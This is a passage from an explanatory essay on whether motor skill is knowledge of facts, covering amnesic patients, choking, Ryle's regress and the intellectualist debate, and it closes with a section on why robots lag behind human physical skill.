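John Krakauer, the neurologist who helped discover the drift away from the target, thinks his field has drawn the wrong lesson from H.M. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), he and the philosopher Jason Stanley point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. They argue that other patients with similar brain damage could not perform such tasks unless somebody instructed them again each day. In 2010, for example, Roy and Park taught a person with amnesia to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess from their appearance. The patient's movements improved from day to day, but only with fresh instructions every day on what each tool was and how to use it. Someone who needs to be told each day what a tool is for would not count as skilled at using it.

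Stanley and Krakauer divide skill into two parts. One is choosing the right action. They think this takes knowledge of facts, and so conclude that skill depends on such knowledge. The other is motor acuity, the gain in precision and smoothness that comes with practice. They think the amnesic patients kept only acuity.

The evidence on strategies partly supports them. Tsay and colleagues say that when people report their aim in a task with left and right reversed, deliberate strategy accounts for more than 90 per cent of the learning. They suggest that H.M. may have worked out strategies within each session and then forgotten them. Unlike a rotation, a reversal requires corrections in the opposite direction from the usual one, so automatic corrections are a poor guide. But reaching for a target is not the same as tracing a star, and forgotten strategies cannot explain why H.M. started the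 later days better than he had started the first. The instructions could not have told him how to move his hand while watching it in a mirror either, since the people giving them presumably could not have described that.

Krakauer argues in *The intelligent reflex* (2019) that many automatic movements started out as deliberate ones. He can still type a PIN that he can no longer recite, though he once had to learn the digits and think about them as he typed. He believes that H.M.'s mirror drawing went through a similar change. If so, a skill that someone cannot describe today may have begun as knowledge they could have stated.

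Automatic movements can also adapt to circumstances without deliberation. Krakauer describes a 1981 experiment in which Marsden and colleagues had people crouch while holding a handle that could suddenly pull them off balance. When the other hand was holding on to a table, a fast reflex straightened that elbow and steadied the body. When that hand held a cup of tea, the reflex reversed, which kept the tea from spilling. Such reflexes begin 50 to 100 milliseconds after the pull, before a voluntary response is possible, so people did not decide how to move their elbow, even though they knew they were holding a cup.

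Krakauer's argument is strongest for tasks that somebody has to explain and for complicated skills such as tennis, in which choosing the right stroke matters as much as making it well. It does not show that people could put into words what they learn about making the stroke. In Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment, everybody knew the correct rule about the rotation, but their hands adapted in a way that made the rule stop working.

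### Practising with few rules

A movement might be harder to disrupt if people learn it without acquiring many rules about it. The psychologist Richard Masters tested this in 1992 by having beginners practise 400 golf putts. One group studied coaching instructions. Another received none and had to call out random letters while putting, to keep them from working out rules. Afterwards, the letter group could state far fewer rules about putting. Both groups then made 100 more putts with money at stake and an expert judging them. The letter group kept improving, but the instructed group did not.

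The letter group stopped calling out letters for this last test, so the task became easier for them just as pressure made it harder for everyone. Two later studies in which some learners kept calling out letters under pressure had conflicting results. Hardy, Mullen and Jones found in 1996 that these learners still improved. Bright and Freedman found in 1998 that they did not, and attributed Masters's result to the relief of dropping the letters. Practising with a second task also tends to slow people down at first, which is a serious drawback when it may not bring an advantage later.

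People taught with a brief analogy may learn a movement in much the same way as people given no verbal instruction. In 2001 Liao and Masters taught beginners the topspin forehand in table tennis by telling them to move the bat as though drawing a right-angled triangle. These learners could state few rules about the stroke, and doing a mental task at the same time did not disrupt it. They had learned from an instruction, as Krakauer would expect, but it did not describe the movement in detail.

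### Choking and experts' poor memory

Experts sometimes fail under pressure. Steve Blass, a successful baseball pitcher, suddenly lost the ability to throw accurately, and many people assumed he was thinking too much. Some philosophers take such cases as evidence that conscious thought plays no part in expert movement.

In *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, Bermúdez discusses two explanations of choking, the failure to perform at one's usual level when a lot depends on it. One is that the player starts to monitor movements that normally run automatically, which disrupts them. The other is that worries about the result take up attention the task needs. In 2011 DeCaro and colleagues found evidence for both. Being watched harmed performance on tasks that people do intuitively, while having a lot to gain or lose harmed performance on tasks that require deliberate thought.

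The philosopher David Papineau distinguishes two ways that skilled players fail, which he calls the yips and choking. The yips suggest that attending to the details of a practised movement can harm it, but the player may still be conscious of those details, or even able to describe them, when she attends to them. In choking, the player fails because she thinks too little about what she is doing. Neither failure shows that she lacks knowledge of her method. Bermúdez concludes from the two that a skilled player should keep her mind on the action she intends, such as getting the ball to the catcher, and off the movements of her arm.

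Experts also remember little of what they have just done. Sian Beilock and colleagues asked golfers to describe the steps in a typical putt and then the steps in the putt they had just made. Experts gave longer descriptions of a typical putt than beginners did, but shorter ones of their own last putt. This pattern is sometimes called expertise-induced amnesia, though the golfers' memory was otherwise normal. The experts had explicit knowledge of putting, and more of it than the beginners. They may also have been aware of the putt as they made it, since people remember little of what they do not attend to. When the experts used an oddly shaped and weighted putter, which forced them to pay attention, they remembered more.

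Some experts can describe their method but describe it wrongly. Coaches teach cricket batters to watch the ball all the way, and experienced batters seem to believe that they do. But Bermúdez notes that experienced batters look ahead to the bounce sooner than less experienced ones. The catchers made a similar mistake about their gaze. Such mistakes are better evidence that experts don't know their own method than short answers are.

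### Unreportable and unconscious

Polanyi's skier may be conscious of the pressure on his shins, the edges of his skis and the lean of his body. But he cannot state the principle that connects these sensations with staying upright, and perhaps cannot say which of them he relies on.

Reports can fail for other reasons too. Wittgenstein pointed out that a person can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to say it, but this does not mean that she hears it unconsciously. A golfer may be aware of her grip during a putt and forget it a minute later. Conversely, a correct report does not always show that someone was aware of what guided her, since she may have worked out the answer afterwards, as the physics student tried to do when he reasoned about the catcher's gaze from first principles.

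To find out whether something is unconscious, researchers need to do more than ask for a description. They can offer a choice of answers, as Fourneret and Jeannerod did, or ask the person to repeat the movement or to act differently on purpose. Tsay and colleagues say that people can usually override a well-practised action, even an automatic one, if they have enough time. People cannot override the shift that a rotation produces. In Taylor's experiment, people who tried to reach straight ahead were still more than 20 degrees off. They had the words for directions, and half of them had been naming their aim by number a few minutes earlier.

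Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants saw every miss and knew that their aim was correct, but they did not know that their hands were overshooting it. The skier is better off, because if a coach tells him to lean less, he can feel the difference and do it.

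## Whether skill is itself knowledge of facts

Philosophers disagree about whether a cyclist knows facts about riding, and whether her skill consists in knowing them. Intellectualists think both are true, though nobody in this debate thinks she has to know the physics of bicycles. Gilbert Ryle believed he could show that the intellectualist view was impossible.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle's argument begins with the doctrine he was attacking:

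1. To do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a truth about how to do it.
2. Considering a truth is itself something she does, and she can do it intelligently or stupidly. A chess player may call to mind a maxim that doesn't fit the position.
3. Considering a truth makes her action intelligent only if she considers it intelligently.
4. So, by the first premise, she must already have considered a second truth, about how to consider the first, and before that a third, and so on without end.
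5. Nobody can complete an endless series of preliminaries, so nobody could ever do anything intelligently.

Ryle rejected the first premise, since people plainly do act intelligently. Hertzberg (2023) gives an everyday version of the argument in *Acting Automatically*. Someone following instructions that call for a screwdriver has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill needed instructions, she would need more instructions for applying the first ones, then more for applying those, and so on.

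Modern intellectualists readily give up the first premise too. In 1975 the philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because she knows that this opens the door, and that she does so without putting the thought into words, even silently. Knowledge of a truth can therefore guide an action without the person considering it. Some scholars think Ryle wanted to establish only this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* also warns against treating his argument, which concerned inner acts of thinking, as one about mental states.

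Critics can restart the regress by replacing "consider" with "use". If a person who uses a truth must know how to use it, then for an intellectualist she must know a second truth, which she must also know how to use, and so on. The usual reply is that only things people do on purpose require know-how. In Ryle's own example, a clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, and a clumsy man who trips does not. Using knowledge is normally more like a reflex than something a person sets out to do.

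In *The Epistemology of Skills*, Pavese doubts that this reply covers every case. A driver who remembers to check her mirror has done something intelligent, though she did not set out to remember. An intellectualist can say that the intelligent act was checking the mirror, which she did on purpose. But forgetting to check is a lapse of skill that involves no deliberate action.

Pavese herself argues that the regress threatens Ryle as much as his opponents. People can use know-how well or badly, whatever it consists of. If using it well always required more know-how, Ryle would face an endless series too. Pavese therefore blames an assumption both sides share, that intelligent behaviour is always skilled. A beginner's first attempts to learn something can be intelligent even though they are not yet skilled.

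The regress therefore counts against the idea that a skilled person thinks before she acts, but it does not refute the view that knowledge shapes her movements without coming to mind.

Ryle had another argument, adapted from Lewis Carroll, about a student who understands the premises of a proof and its conclusion but cannot see that one follows from the other. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. He accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Learning more truths of this kind will not help, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. Jason Stanley replies that such a student has not really understood the word "if". This may be right, but it makes understanding a truth partly a matter of being able to do something with it, which is close to what Ryle thought.

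### Knowing a way to ride

In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism with an argument from grammar. A woman who knows where her piano is knows the answer to a question, such as that it is in the front room. "She knows how to play the piano" has the same grammatical form as "She knows where her piano is", so if it is true, she should know an answer to the question of how she could play it. One answer is enough, since a cook who knows only one recipe for pasta still knows how to make pasta.

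*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes the conclusion that a cyclist called Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride, and she grasps this fact "under a practical mode of presentation".

The grammar is less uniform outside English. In French, "Marie sait nager" literally means "Marie knows to swim", with no "how", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowing that never introduces a question or a that-clause. Intellectualists answer that if a Russian sentence is true exactly when its English translation is, whatever makes the English true also makes the Russian true. Their argument then depends entirely on whether their account of the English sentence is right.

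Ryle also objected that people learn skills by degrees but facts all at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intellectualists reply that people can also know facts by degrees, as when someone partly knows who came to a party.

The condition about a practical mode of presentation is meant to deal with cases in which someone knows the relevant fact but lacks the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She is right, and he believes her. He now knows of a way of swimming that it is a way for him to swim, but he still can't swim. Brogaard (2012), in *Knowledge-How*, imagines Tim, a philosophy professor and committed intellectualist, who studies two manuals before a skiing holiday. He knows that the tips of the skis should be closer together than the tails when he wants to slow down, but when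 he arrives at the resort he finds that he doesn't know how to ski.

Stanley and Williamson answer that people can grasp the same fact in different ways. A man notices in a shop mirror that somebody's coat is torn, and a moment later realises that the coat is his own. He takes it off to look only after realising this. Similarly, they think, Hannah and a spectator can both know that a certain way of riding is a way for Hannah to ride, but only Hannah grasps this fact practically.

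This practical grasp has to distinguish Hannah from the well-informed spectator without simply meaning that Hannah can ride. If it includes being able to ride, then her ability explains the difference and the fact adds little. If it does not, somebody could have it and still fall off. John Koethe objected in 2002 that the notion covertly reintroduces know-how, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it cannot solve the swimmer's problem.

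Stanley later tried to explain skill without appealing to a special, practical way of grasping facts. When an instructor tells a beginner "You could swim like that", the sentence may mean that he could do so after lessons or that he could do so as he is now, and it is true only in the first sense. Glick's counterexample is Mary, a good swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though nothing else about her body changes. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim as she is now, but she would still drown. The case is slightly odd, since someone who would drown is not obviously able to swim, but it suggests that the problem lies in how people grasp the fact, not in which fact they grasp.

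Pavese tries to explain practical grasp by comparing it to a computer program. A program for multiplying might consist of repeated additions, which the machine can already do. On this account, a person grasps a task practically if she represents it as an arrangement of steps she can already carry out. A rider might represent balancing as turning the handlebars towards the lean at a speed that follows the speed of the roll, which is roughly how Doyle's riders steered.

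This partly answers Koethe's complaint, because it explains a complicated ability by simpler ones instead of assuming it. But the simplest steps are still abilities, and the instructions may be nothing like thoughts. Some critics object that the nervous system controls movement with representations that do not use concepts, and Pavese now accepts that some practical representations are of this kind. An intellectualist could then agree with a movement scientist about everything that happens in the rider's nervous system and disagree only about whether to call it knowledge of a fact.

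### Ability without know-how, and know-how without ability

Being able to do something is not enough for knowing how to do it, which counts against the view that know-how is simply ability, a view Ryle's readers often take him to have held. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but Susie unknowingly taps on the cigarette packet whenever she smokes, and the tapping infuriates him. She can annoy him whenever she tries, but she does not know how to annoy him. Both sides accept this verdict, and many philosophers explain it by saying that she cannot annoy him intentionally.

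The philosophers John Bengson and Marc Moffett described a similar case that comes closer to real skill. A skater called Irina thinks that a jump called the salchow starts from the front inside edge of the skate and ends on the front outside edge, when both should be back edges. But a neurological disorder makes her move differently from how she thinks she moves, so she lands the jump correctly. Bengson and Moffett say that she does not know how to do a salchow. Brogaard finds it odd to say this of someone who does one every day.

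If false beliefs about one's own movements ruled out know-how, most people in the catching experiments would not know how to catch. Irina's case is different because she relies on her false belief, and her disorder happens to correct the resulting error in her movements. The catchers' false beliefs about their gaze seem to play no part in how they catch.

Early intellectualists also argued that people can know how to do things they cannot do. They said that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, and that a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt he has never managed. Their opponents reply that the pianist still has a general ability and has lost only the means to use it, while the instructor knows how one does the stunt but not how to do it himself. Many recent intellectualists, including Pavese, agree that know-how and ability go together. They hold that someone who properly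 grasps a way to ride thereby has the ability to ride.

### Lucky instructions

A belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge, as Gettier's cases show. If know-how is knowledge of a fact, this kind of luck should rule it out too. In 2011 the philosopher Yuri Cath argued that know-how is compatible with such luck. His character Charlie knows nothing about light fittings and looks up how to change a bulb in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The instructions are correct, and he understands them. But a disgruntled author has filled the rest of the book with misleading instructions, so Charlie was extremely lucky to find correct ones. He seems to know how to change a bulb without knowing that this is the way to do it.

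Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, asked people with no stake in the argument about other cases. In one story, Alvin wants to email whoever won a promotion. He thinks Ed won and that he remembers Ed's address. In fact Susan won and the address is hers, so the email reaches the right person. In another, Alvin hates cruises and wants to lose a lottery whose prize is a cruise. He picks one of a million numbers and loses. In the versions without luck, Alvin is right about Susan and her address, or he knows which number will win because his boss has rigged the draw. People rated each statement about these cases from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree).

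| Statement about Alvin | Email, no luck | Email, luck | Lottery, no luck | Lottery, luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He knows the relevant fact | 33 | −14 | 42 | 15 |
| He knows how to do it | 40 | 4 | 39 | −7 |
| He did it intentionally | 43 | −10 | 44 | 2 |

The email columns are averages over that story and two similar ones, from 478 people in all. Another 157 people read about the lottery.

Luck clearly lowers people's willingness to credit know-how, which weakens arguments that rely on the intuition about Charlie. But the average know-how rating in the lucky email stories was close to neutral and the answers varied widely, so people were divided. Everyone also answered the question about knowing the fact first, which may have influenced their later answers.

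A more serious limitation is that neither story involves a lasting skill. Charlie can go on changing bulbs for the rest of his life, while Alvin succeeds once by luck. A better test would be a person who learned to swim from the only accurate page in a bad manual, since probably few people would deny that she knows how to swim.

Brogaard suggests that an ability can provide the grounds that a lucky belief lacks. Once Charlie can change a bulb in a certain way, his belief that this is a way for him to do it is no longer true just by luck, whatever he thinks of the book. This defends intellectualism against Cath's example, but it gives ability the role that evidence plays in ordinary knowledge of facts.

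Another of Cath's cases involves a lost belief rather than a lucky one. Jodie suffers from false memories. She learns to juggle on Saturday. On Sunday a device that detects false memories goes off by mistake, and she stops believing that the way she learned is a way to juggle. She can still juggle, and she still seems to know how. If so, know-how does not even require belief.

### Athletes who deny what they do

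Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson argued for the same conclusion in 2016, using real skills instead of invented devices. Ball players do not follow a ball smoothly with their eyes all the way into their hands. Once or more during the flight, their gaze jumps ahead of it. The players sincerely believe that they watch the ball the whole time. The argument can run like this:

1. If intellectualism is true, a player who knows how to catch knows, of the way she catches, that it is a way for her to catch.
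2. Nobody knows something without believing it.
3. Looking ahead of the ball is part of the way she catches.
4. She does not believe this. She believes that she watches the ball throughout.
5. So she does not know, of the way she catches, that it is a way for her to catch.

She obviously knows how to catch, so intellectualism must be false. The argument would work equally well with the students who thought their gaze goes up and then down, or with the cyclists who said they begin a turn by steering into it.

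An intellectualist might reply that the player knows her way of catching under a looser description, such as running to meet the ball and closing her hands on it. She does believe that this is a way to catch, but so does someone who drops every ball. The intellectualist then needs the practical grasp to explain why she can catch and the other person can't.

A better reply is that a person can have a true belief about something she describes wrongly. A man may know that the bird on the fence woke him, while wrongly thinking it is a thrush. Stanley describes a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out how he fights left-handers and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The ball player could likewise catch a ball and say truly, "This is how I do it," though she is wrong about what her eyes were doing. On this reading, step 5 does not follow from step 4.

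The encyclopedia raises the problem that pointing at one of a boxer's performances may not pick out his whole way of fighting, since a way of fighting is general and he may show only part of it on any one occasion. The same problem arises for the ball player. Her way of catching covers high balls, low balls and balls she has never faced, and one catch does not show how she would deal with the others.

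If pointing is not enough, intellectualists have to credit the player with a belief she would deny, as well as the contrary belief she states. Philosophers do sometimes describe people this way. For example, a woman who insists that a glass floor is safe but cannot make herself step onto it seems, in some sense, to believe it is dangerous. She, however, feels afraid and knows what she is afraid of, while the ball player feels no conflict.

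The main argument for the unstated belief comes from an account of belief that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defends. On this account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. The encyclopedia applies this to a player called Athena, who repeatedly and intentionally catches the ball by a certain method. She is therefore disposed to act as the method requires, and doing so tends to get her what she wants. So she believes that the method is a way for her to catch the ball, whatever she says.

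By the same account, though, she also has the false belief, because she acts on it when she teaches a beginner to watch the ball all the way. She would then have two contradictory beliefs, one guiding her eyes and the other her coaching. This is possible, since people do hold inconsistent beliefs. But a belief can normally be used for more than one purpose, and she cannot use the one that guides her eyes to advise the beginner or to predict what a film of her eyes would show.

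The account also attributes beliefs very freely. When Athena runs for a ball, her leg muscles contract in a certain order, and this too reliably helps her get what she wants. By the same reasoning, she believes that contracting them in that order is a way to catch. Intellectualists can accept this, but they then lose the distinction between conforming to a rule and being guided by one, since a person would count as having a belief about every regular feature of a successful deliberate action. Stalnaker himself suggested that intellectualism about know-how, understood in this way, is a form of anti-intellectualism about belief.

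Brogaard rejects step 2 instead. She points out that people say a hamster knows how to find its food tray, though they hesitate to credit it with beliefs. In her view, some abilities carry information about how to do something and are a primitive kind of knowledge that does not involve belief. This accounts for both Jodie and the ball player. But it also means that they can know a fact without believing it, and many philosophers would say that this is no longer knowledge of a fact.

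Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, offer a version of intellectualism that depends less on general beliefs about method. They define a skill as a disposition to form the knowledge needed to guide an action at the moment of acting. A skilled outfielder's skill lets her know, as each ball approaches, that she should raise her mitt now, without relying on a general truth about when to raise it. This also answers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection that experts respond to situations no rule anticipates. Dreyfus compared beginners' rules to training wheels. Stanley and Williamson agree that experts don't rely on general rules, but they deny that all reasons are general rules.

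Their theory fits Athena's case better, because it does not require her to have any opinion about how she usually moves her eyes. But if knowledge such as "look there now" guides each jump of her gaze, she must lose it almost at once, since a moment later she will say that she never took her eyes off the ball. Expert golfers do forget how they have just putted, but Athena is also sure of the opposite of what happened. The theory is more plausible for things players can notice and report, such as when to leap or whether a defender is about to fall for a feint.

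### Facts and motor acuity

Everyone agrees that some of what helps an athlete, such as strength, is not knowledge. Stanley and Williamson compare two weightlifters with the same technique, one of whom can bench-press 100 pounds and the other 150. The second is stronger but no more skilled. Motor acuity, or precision of movement, is harder to classify because it comes from practice and seems to be part of the skill.

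Stanley and Krakauer separate acuity from knowledge of facts, which is a more modest position than the one Stanley defended in 2001. If acuity is part of skill but not knowledge, some of what a player gains through practice is not knowledge of facts.

Stanley and Williamson later used acuity in a way that brings back the worry about smuggling. They imagine John, a brilliant neuroscientist paralysed from birth, who has learned everything an ideal science of movement has published. After an operation he can move. His acuity then lets him grasp truths he could not grasp before, and grasping them allows him to ride a bicycle. A person therefore needs a trained or trainable body to grasp the truths that make the difference. Stanley and Williamson can agree with an opponent that John has gained an ability, and add that he has gained knowledge through it.

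In *Knowledge and skill*, Van Dijk and Bongers (2013) see an apparent contradiction in Stanley and Krakauer's position, because arguing that skill depends on knowledge requires first treating the two as separate things. This is not obviously a contradiction, since a fire depends on oxygen without being oxygen. But showing that skill depends on knowledge does not show that skill is knowledge.

There is good reason to think that skill depends on knowledge of facts. *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport* (Toner, 2014) supports Stanley and Krakauer's claim that athletes rely on facts to maintain and improve their skills. Pavese argues that skill must include knowledge that instruction can update, because spoken feedback helps people learn swimming, tennis, surgery and music. A pupil who hears that her elbow is too low can try raising it, see what happens and change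 her mind, which looks like revising beliefs in the light of evidence.

Pavese also revives Aristotle's argument that a skill, unlike a mere habit, can be used to produce opposite results. A doctor who knows what makes people well also knows what would make them ill, and a good chess player can lose on purpose because she can see which move would win.

These arguments work best for choosing what to do and correcting faults that a coach can name. They are much weaker for the shift in movement that people develop when a computer rotates their cursor. That shift grows even when it spoils a deliberate aim that was already right. Najenson and Fresco (2021), in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How*, think neither side has yet explained what practice contributes to know-how or how a person's information relates to the variability of her movements.

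### What the cyclist knows on either view

If intellectualism is true, Hannah knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle. This fact does not involve mass, torque or the square of the speed. She can know that a way of riding works without knowing why, just as a child can know that a switch turns on the light without having heard of electricity. If Ryle was right instead, she has an ability that does not consist in knowing any fact, and it does not follow that she knows any mechanics. Both views are therefore consistent with the claim that people can ride without knowing the science.

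A cyclist who is ignorant of mechanics does not establish the much stronger claim that skill involves no knowledge of facts. Hannah may have a false theory of balance and still know that the brakes are weak when wet, that a bicycle is easier to balance once it is rolling and that she should look where she wants to go. Establishing the stronger claim would require finding a skilled person who had no relevant factual knowledge. Amnesic patients are the nearest candidates, but they heard the instructions again before each session.

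The dispute affects what to say about a rider's method. For an intellectualist, Hannah literally knows how she rides, because she knows of a certain way of riding that it is hers, even if she would describe it wrongly. For Ryle, there may be no such fact for her to know, and her wrong description is a mistake about herself. Neither view implies that she can tell which hills are too steep for her, since she can know a way to ride and still be badly wrong about where it will work.

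## Why robots lag human physical skill

Robot arms have welded car frames for decades, but at the start of 2026 no robot could clean up a kitchen after a meal. One popular explanation is that engineers cannot program a skill that nobody can put into words.

### The argument from what people cannot say

The argument runs like this:

1. A robot that works by programmed rules can have a skill only if somebody states the rules.
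2. People who have the skill cannot state its rules.
3. So a robot that works by programmed rules lacks the skill.

In a 2014 paper on automation and employment, the economist David Autor gave the name Polanyi's paradox to the difficulty of programming machines to do what people can do but cannot explain. People break an egg on the edge of a bowl or recognise a bird from a glimpse, he observed, but they understand only tacitly how they do it, so they cannot tell a programmer. He did not think the obstacle was permanent, because engineers could simplify a robot's surroundings until simple rules were good enough, or build machines that work out the rules from examples.

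The second premise has good support, at least for the details of movement, since catchers misdescribe their gaze and cyclists misdescribe how they begin a turn. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that a robot must follow the same rules people do. Chess masters cannot fully explain how they find good moves, yet chess programs came to beat them by searching enormous numbers of positions, which no master does.

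### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found that physical skill was harder to program than reasoning. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned were already doing about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and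 unreliable.

Hans Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. The survival of humans and their ancestors has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are well organised for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, though this was not apparent until computers gave them something to compare themselves with. From the wiring of the retina, he estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match the retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. He also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

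Polanyi's paradox attributes the lag to people's inability to describe their skills, whereas Moravec attributed it to the size of the task. On his account, walking would be hard to program even if a walker could dictate every rule, because following the rules would take so much computation and built-in knowledge. The two explanations are easy to confuse because people usually cannot describe the skills that evolved long ago. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in 1986 that we are least aware of what our minds do best.

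Language helps to test Polanyi's paradox against the evolutionary account. Native speakers cannot state most of their grammar, so Polanyi's paradox applies to speaking as it does to catching a ball. But language is far younger than seeing or walking, so on the evolutionary account it should be easier for machines. Computers became fluent before they could reliably load a dishwasher, which favours the evolutionary account, although they did so by learning from examples, as Autor had suggested they might.

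Robots still lag behind people in physical skill, even though a single data-centre chip can now do more than ten trillion operations a second. Moravec had expected robots to need instinctive knowledge as well as computing speed. This knowledge, which took millions of years to evolve, tells a person how hard to throw a stone or when a height is dangerous.

### A written rule for touching a whiteboard

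Engineers can write good rules for some kinds of physical contact. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left the robot maker Boston Dynamics, gives the example of a robot arm drawing on a whiteboard without crushing the tip of the marker. Roboticists have known how to do this for more than 40 years. They program the arm to behave as if an imaginary spring and shock absorber connected it to a target:

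F = K(x_d − x) + B(v_d − v)

F is the force the arm applies in one direction. The marker's tip is at position x and moves at speed v, and x_d and v_d are the position and speed the programmer wants. K is the stiffness of the spring, in newtons per metre of stretch. B is the strength of the shock absorber, which damps differences in speed and stops the arm from bouncing.

Suppose the programmer sets the target 2 centimetres behind the surface of the board. The marker stops at the board, so both speeds are zero and only the spring, which stays stretched by 0.02 metres, exerts a force. At K = 100 N/m, the marker presses with 100 × 0.02 = 2 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple. At K = 10,000 N/m, it presses with 200 newtons, the weight of about 20 kilograms, which would ruin the tip.

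A soft spring also limits the force when the programmer misjudges the board's position. If the board is a centimetre closer than the programmer thought, the soft arm presses with 3 newtons and the stiff one with 300. But softness is a drawback along the surface, where 1 newton of friction on the tip puts the soft arm's line a centimetre out of place and the stiff arm's only a tenth of a millimetre. The programmer therefore makes the spring soft towards the board and stiff along it.

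The rule came from mechanics, so nobody had to ask a good draughtsman how he holds his pen, and it works whether or not people do anything similar. But Kuindersma says such methods need a lot of knowledge about the robot, the surroundings and the task. Somebody has to know where the board is and in which direction the robot should be soft. In a stranger's kitchen, a wet glass, a sponge and a sticking drawer call for different targets and stiffnesses, and the programmer would have to anticipate every case. A person who frees a sticking drawer makes such choices without being able to list them, so Polanyi's paradox still applies to a programmer who wants to copy her.

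As Autor suggested, companies can use simpler machines where they can control the surroundings. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction-cup grippers have developed together, so that suction is now the easiest way for robots to grab a parcel.

### Learning to walk without being told how

Most designers of humanoid robots no longer write out how the robot should walk. They start with a simulation, a program that predicts how a model of the robot moves when its motors apply force. Then they write a reward, a score the computer calculates many times a second. A reward for walking might add points for moving at the requested speed and subtract points for falling, wasting energy or jerking the joints.

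The policy is a neural network that takes in sensor readings, such as joint angles and body tilt, and outputs motor commands. At first its commands are close to random and the simulated robot falls over immediately. The training program tries variations and adjusts the network to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. After a huge number of attempts, the simulated robot walks. This method is called reinforcement learning.

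Engineers then copy the policy onto a real robot, which never quite matches the simulation. To prepare for this, they usually vary the simulated friction, weights and motor strengths at random during training. A policy that can walk under all these conditions has a good chance of walking under the real ones.

Robots also had to survive their mistakes. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that a robot with conventional motors "just breaks" when its policy fails in the real world. The electric motors he developed give a little under impact and have become cheaper over the past decade. Moravec foresaw much of this in 1991, predicting that from about 2020 robots would rehearse a job in simulation and learn from a simulated bang of the elbow as if it were real.

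In this process, engineers only have to define what counts as walking well. Nobody states how to do it, just as a spectator can judge a catch without knowing how the fielder made it.

For manual tasks, engineers more often train policies on demonstrations. In Benjie Holson's account, quoted by his colleague Brooks, a person controls the robot like a puppet, for instance by moving a second copy of it, and repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. The method suits towels, which can bunch up in far more ways than any programmer could list. Since 2023 many designers have built such policies on networks that can already interpret pictures and text, so that people can instruct the robot in words. These are called vision-language-action models.

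A robot policy trained only on successful demonstrations can fail when its own small errors lead it into situations the demonstrator never encountered. *π*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, compares its remedy to the way a person learns to assemble boxes. After the demonstrations, a coach corrects the robot's mistakes as it works, and then the robot practises by itself.

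With learned control, a robot can now gain a skill without anyone stating the rules, so the first premise of the argument no longer holds. If such a robot is still clumsy, there must be another reason.

### When an AI writes the rules

Programmed rules have also returned, but without any skilled person stating them. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes an AI model that writes a program for a two-armed robot, runs it and revises it based on what went wrong. The finished program is frozen. It uses the robot's cameras, but neither a person nor the AI model chooses its actions. Frozen programs for eight jobs, including taking the cap off a bottle and packing a pair of shoes in a box, succeeded in 221 of 240 trials.

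The researchers compared several kinds of human help for the AI model on one task, plugging a charger into a socket. They tested each finished program 30 times.

| Help during development | Success | Hours of development |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in words, on request | 60% | 5.9 |
| Words and videos of a person's hands, on request | 73% | 3.8 |
| Words and demonstrations in which a person guided the robot's arms, on request | 87% | 3.7 |
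| The same words and guided demonstrations, all supplied at the start | 53% | 7.2 |
| Words and guided demonstrations on request, with simulation whenever the AI model wanted it | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guided demonstrations first, then ten rounds of work in simulation only | 0% | 3.5 |

Words alone produced a program that worked 60 per cent of the time, and guiding the arms added 27 percentage points. But the same demonstrations did worse than words when the AI model received them all at the start, so timing mattered at least as much as the form of the help. The first three rows therefore do not simply measure how much people know but cannot say. The researchers also developed only one program under each condition. Thirty trials show how reliable each program is, but not whether a second attempt would have produced one as good.

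The program in the last row failed while trying to grasp the plug. The simulated pictures were cleaner than real ones, and the real depth camera has blind spots at close range that the simulation lacked.

AI models also rely on the tools that engineers give them. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that the CaP-Agent0 system, using only low-level commands, matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. The failure in the title refers to models without such a system around them.

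### What robots can and cannot do

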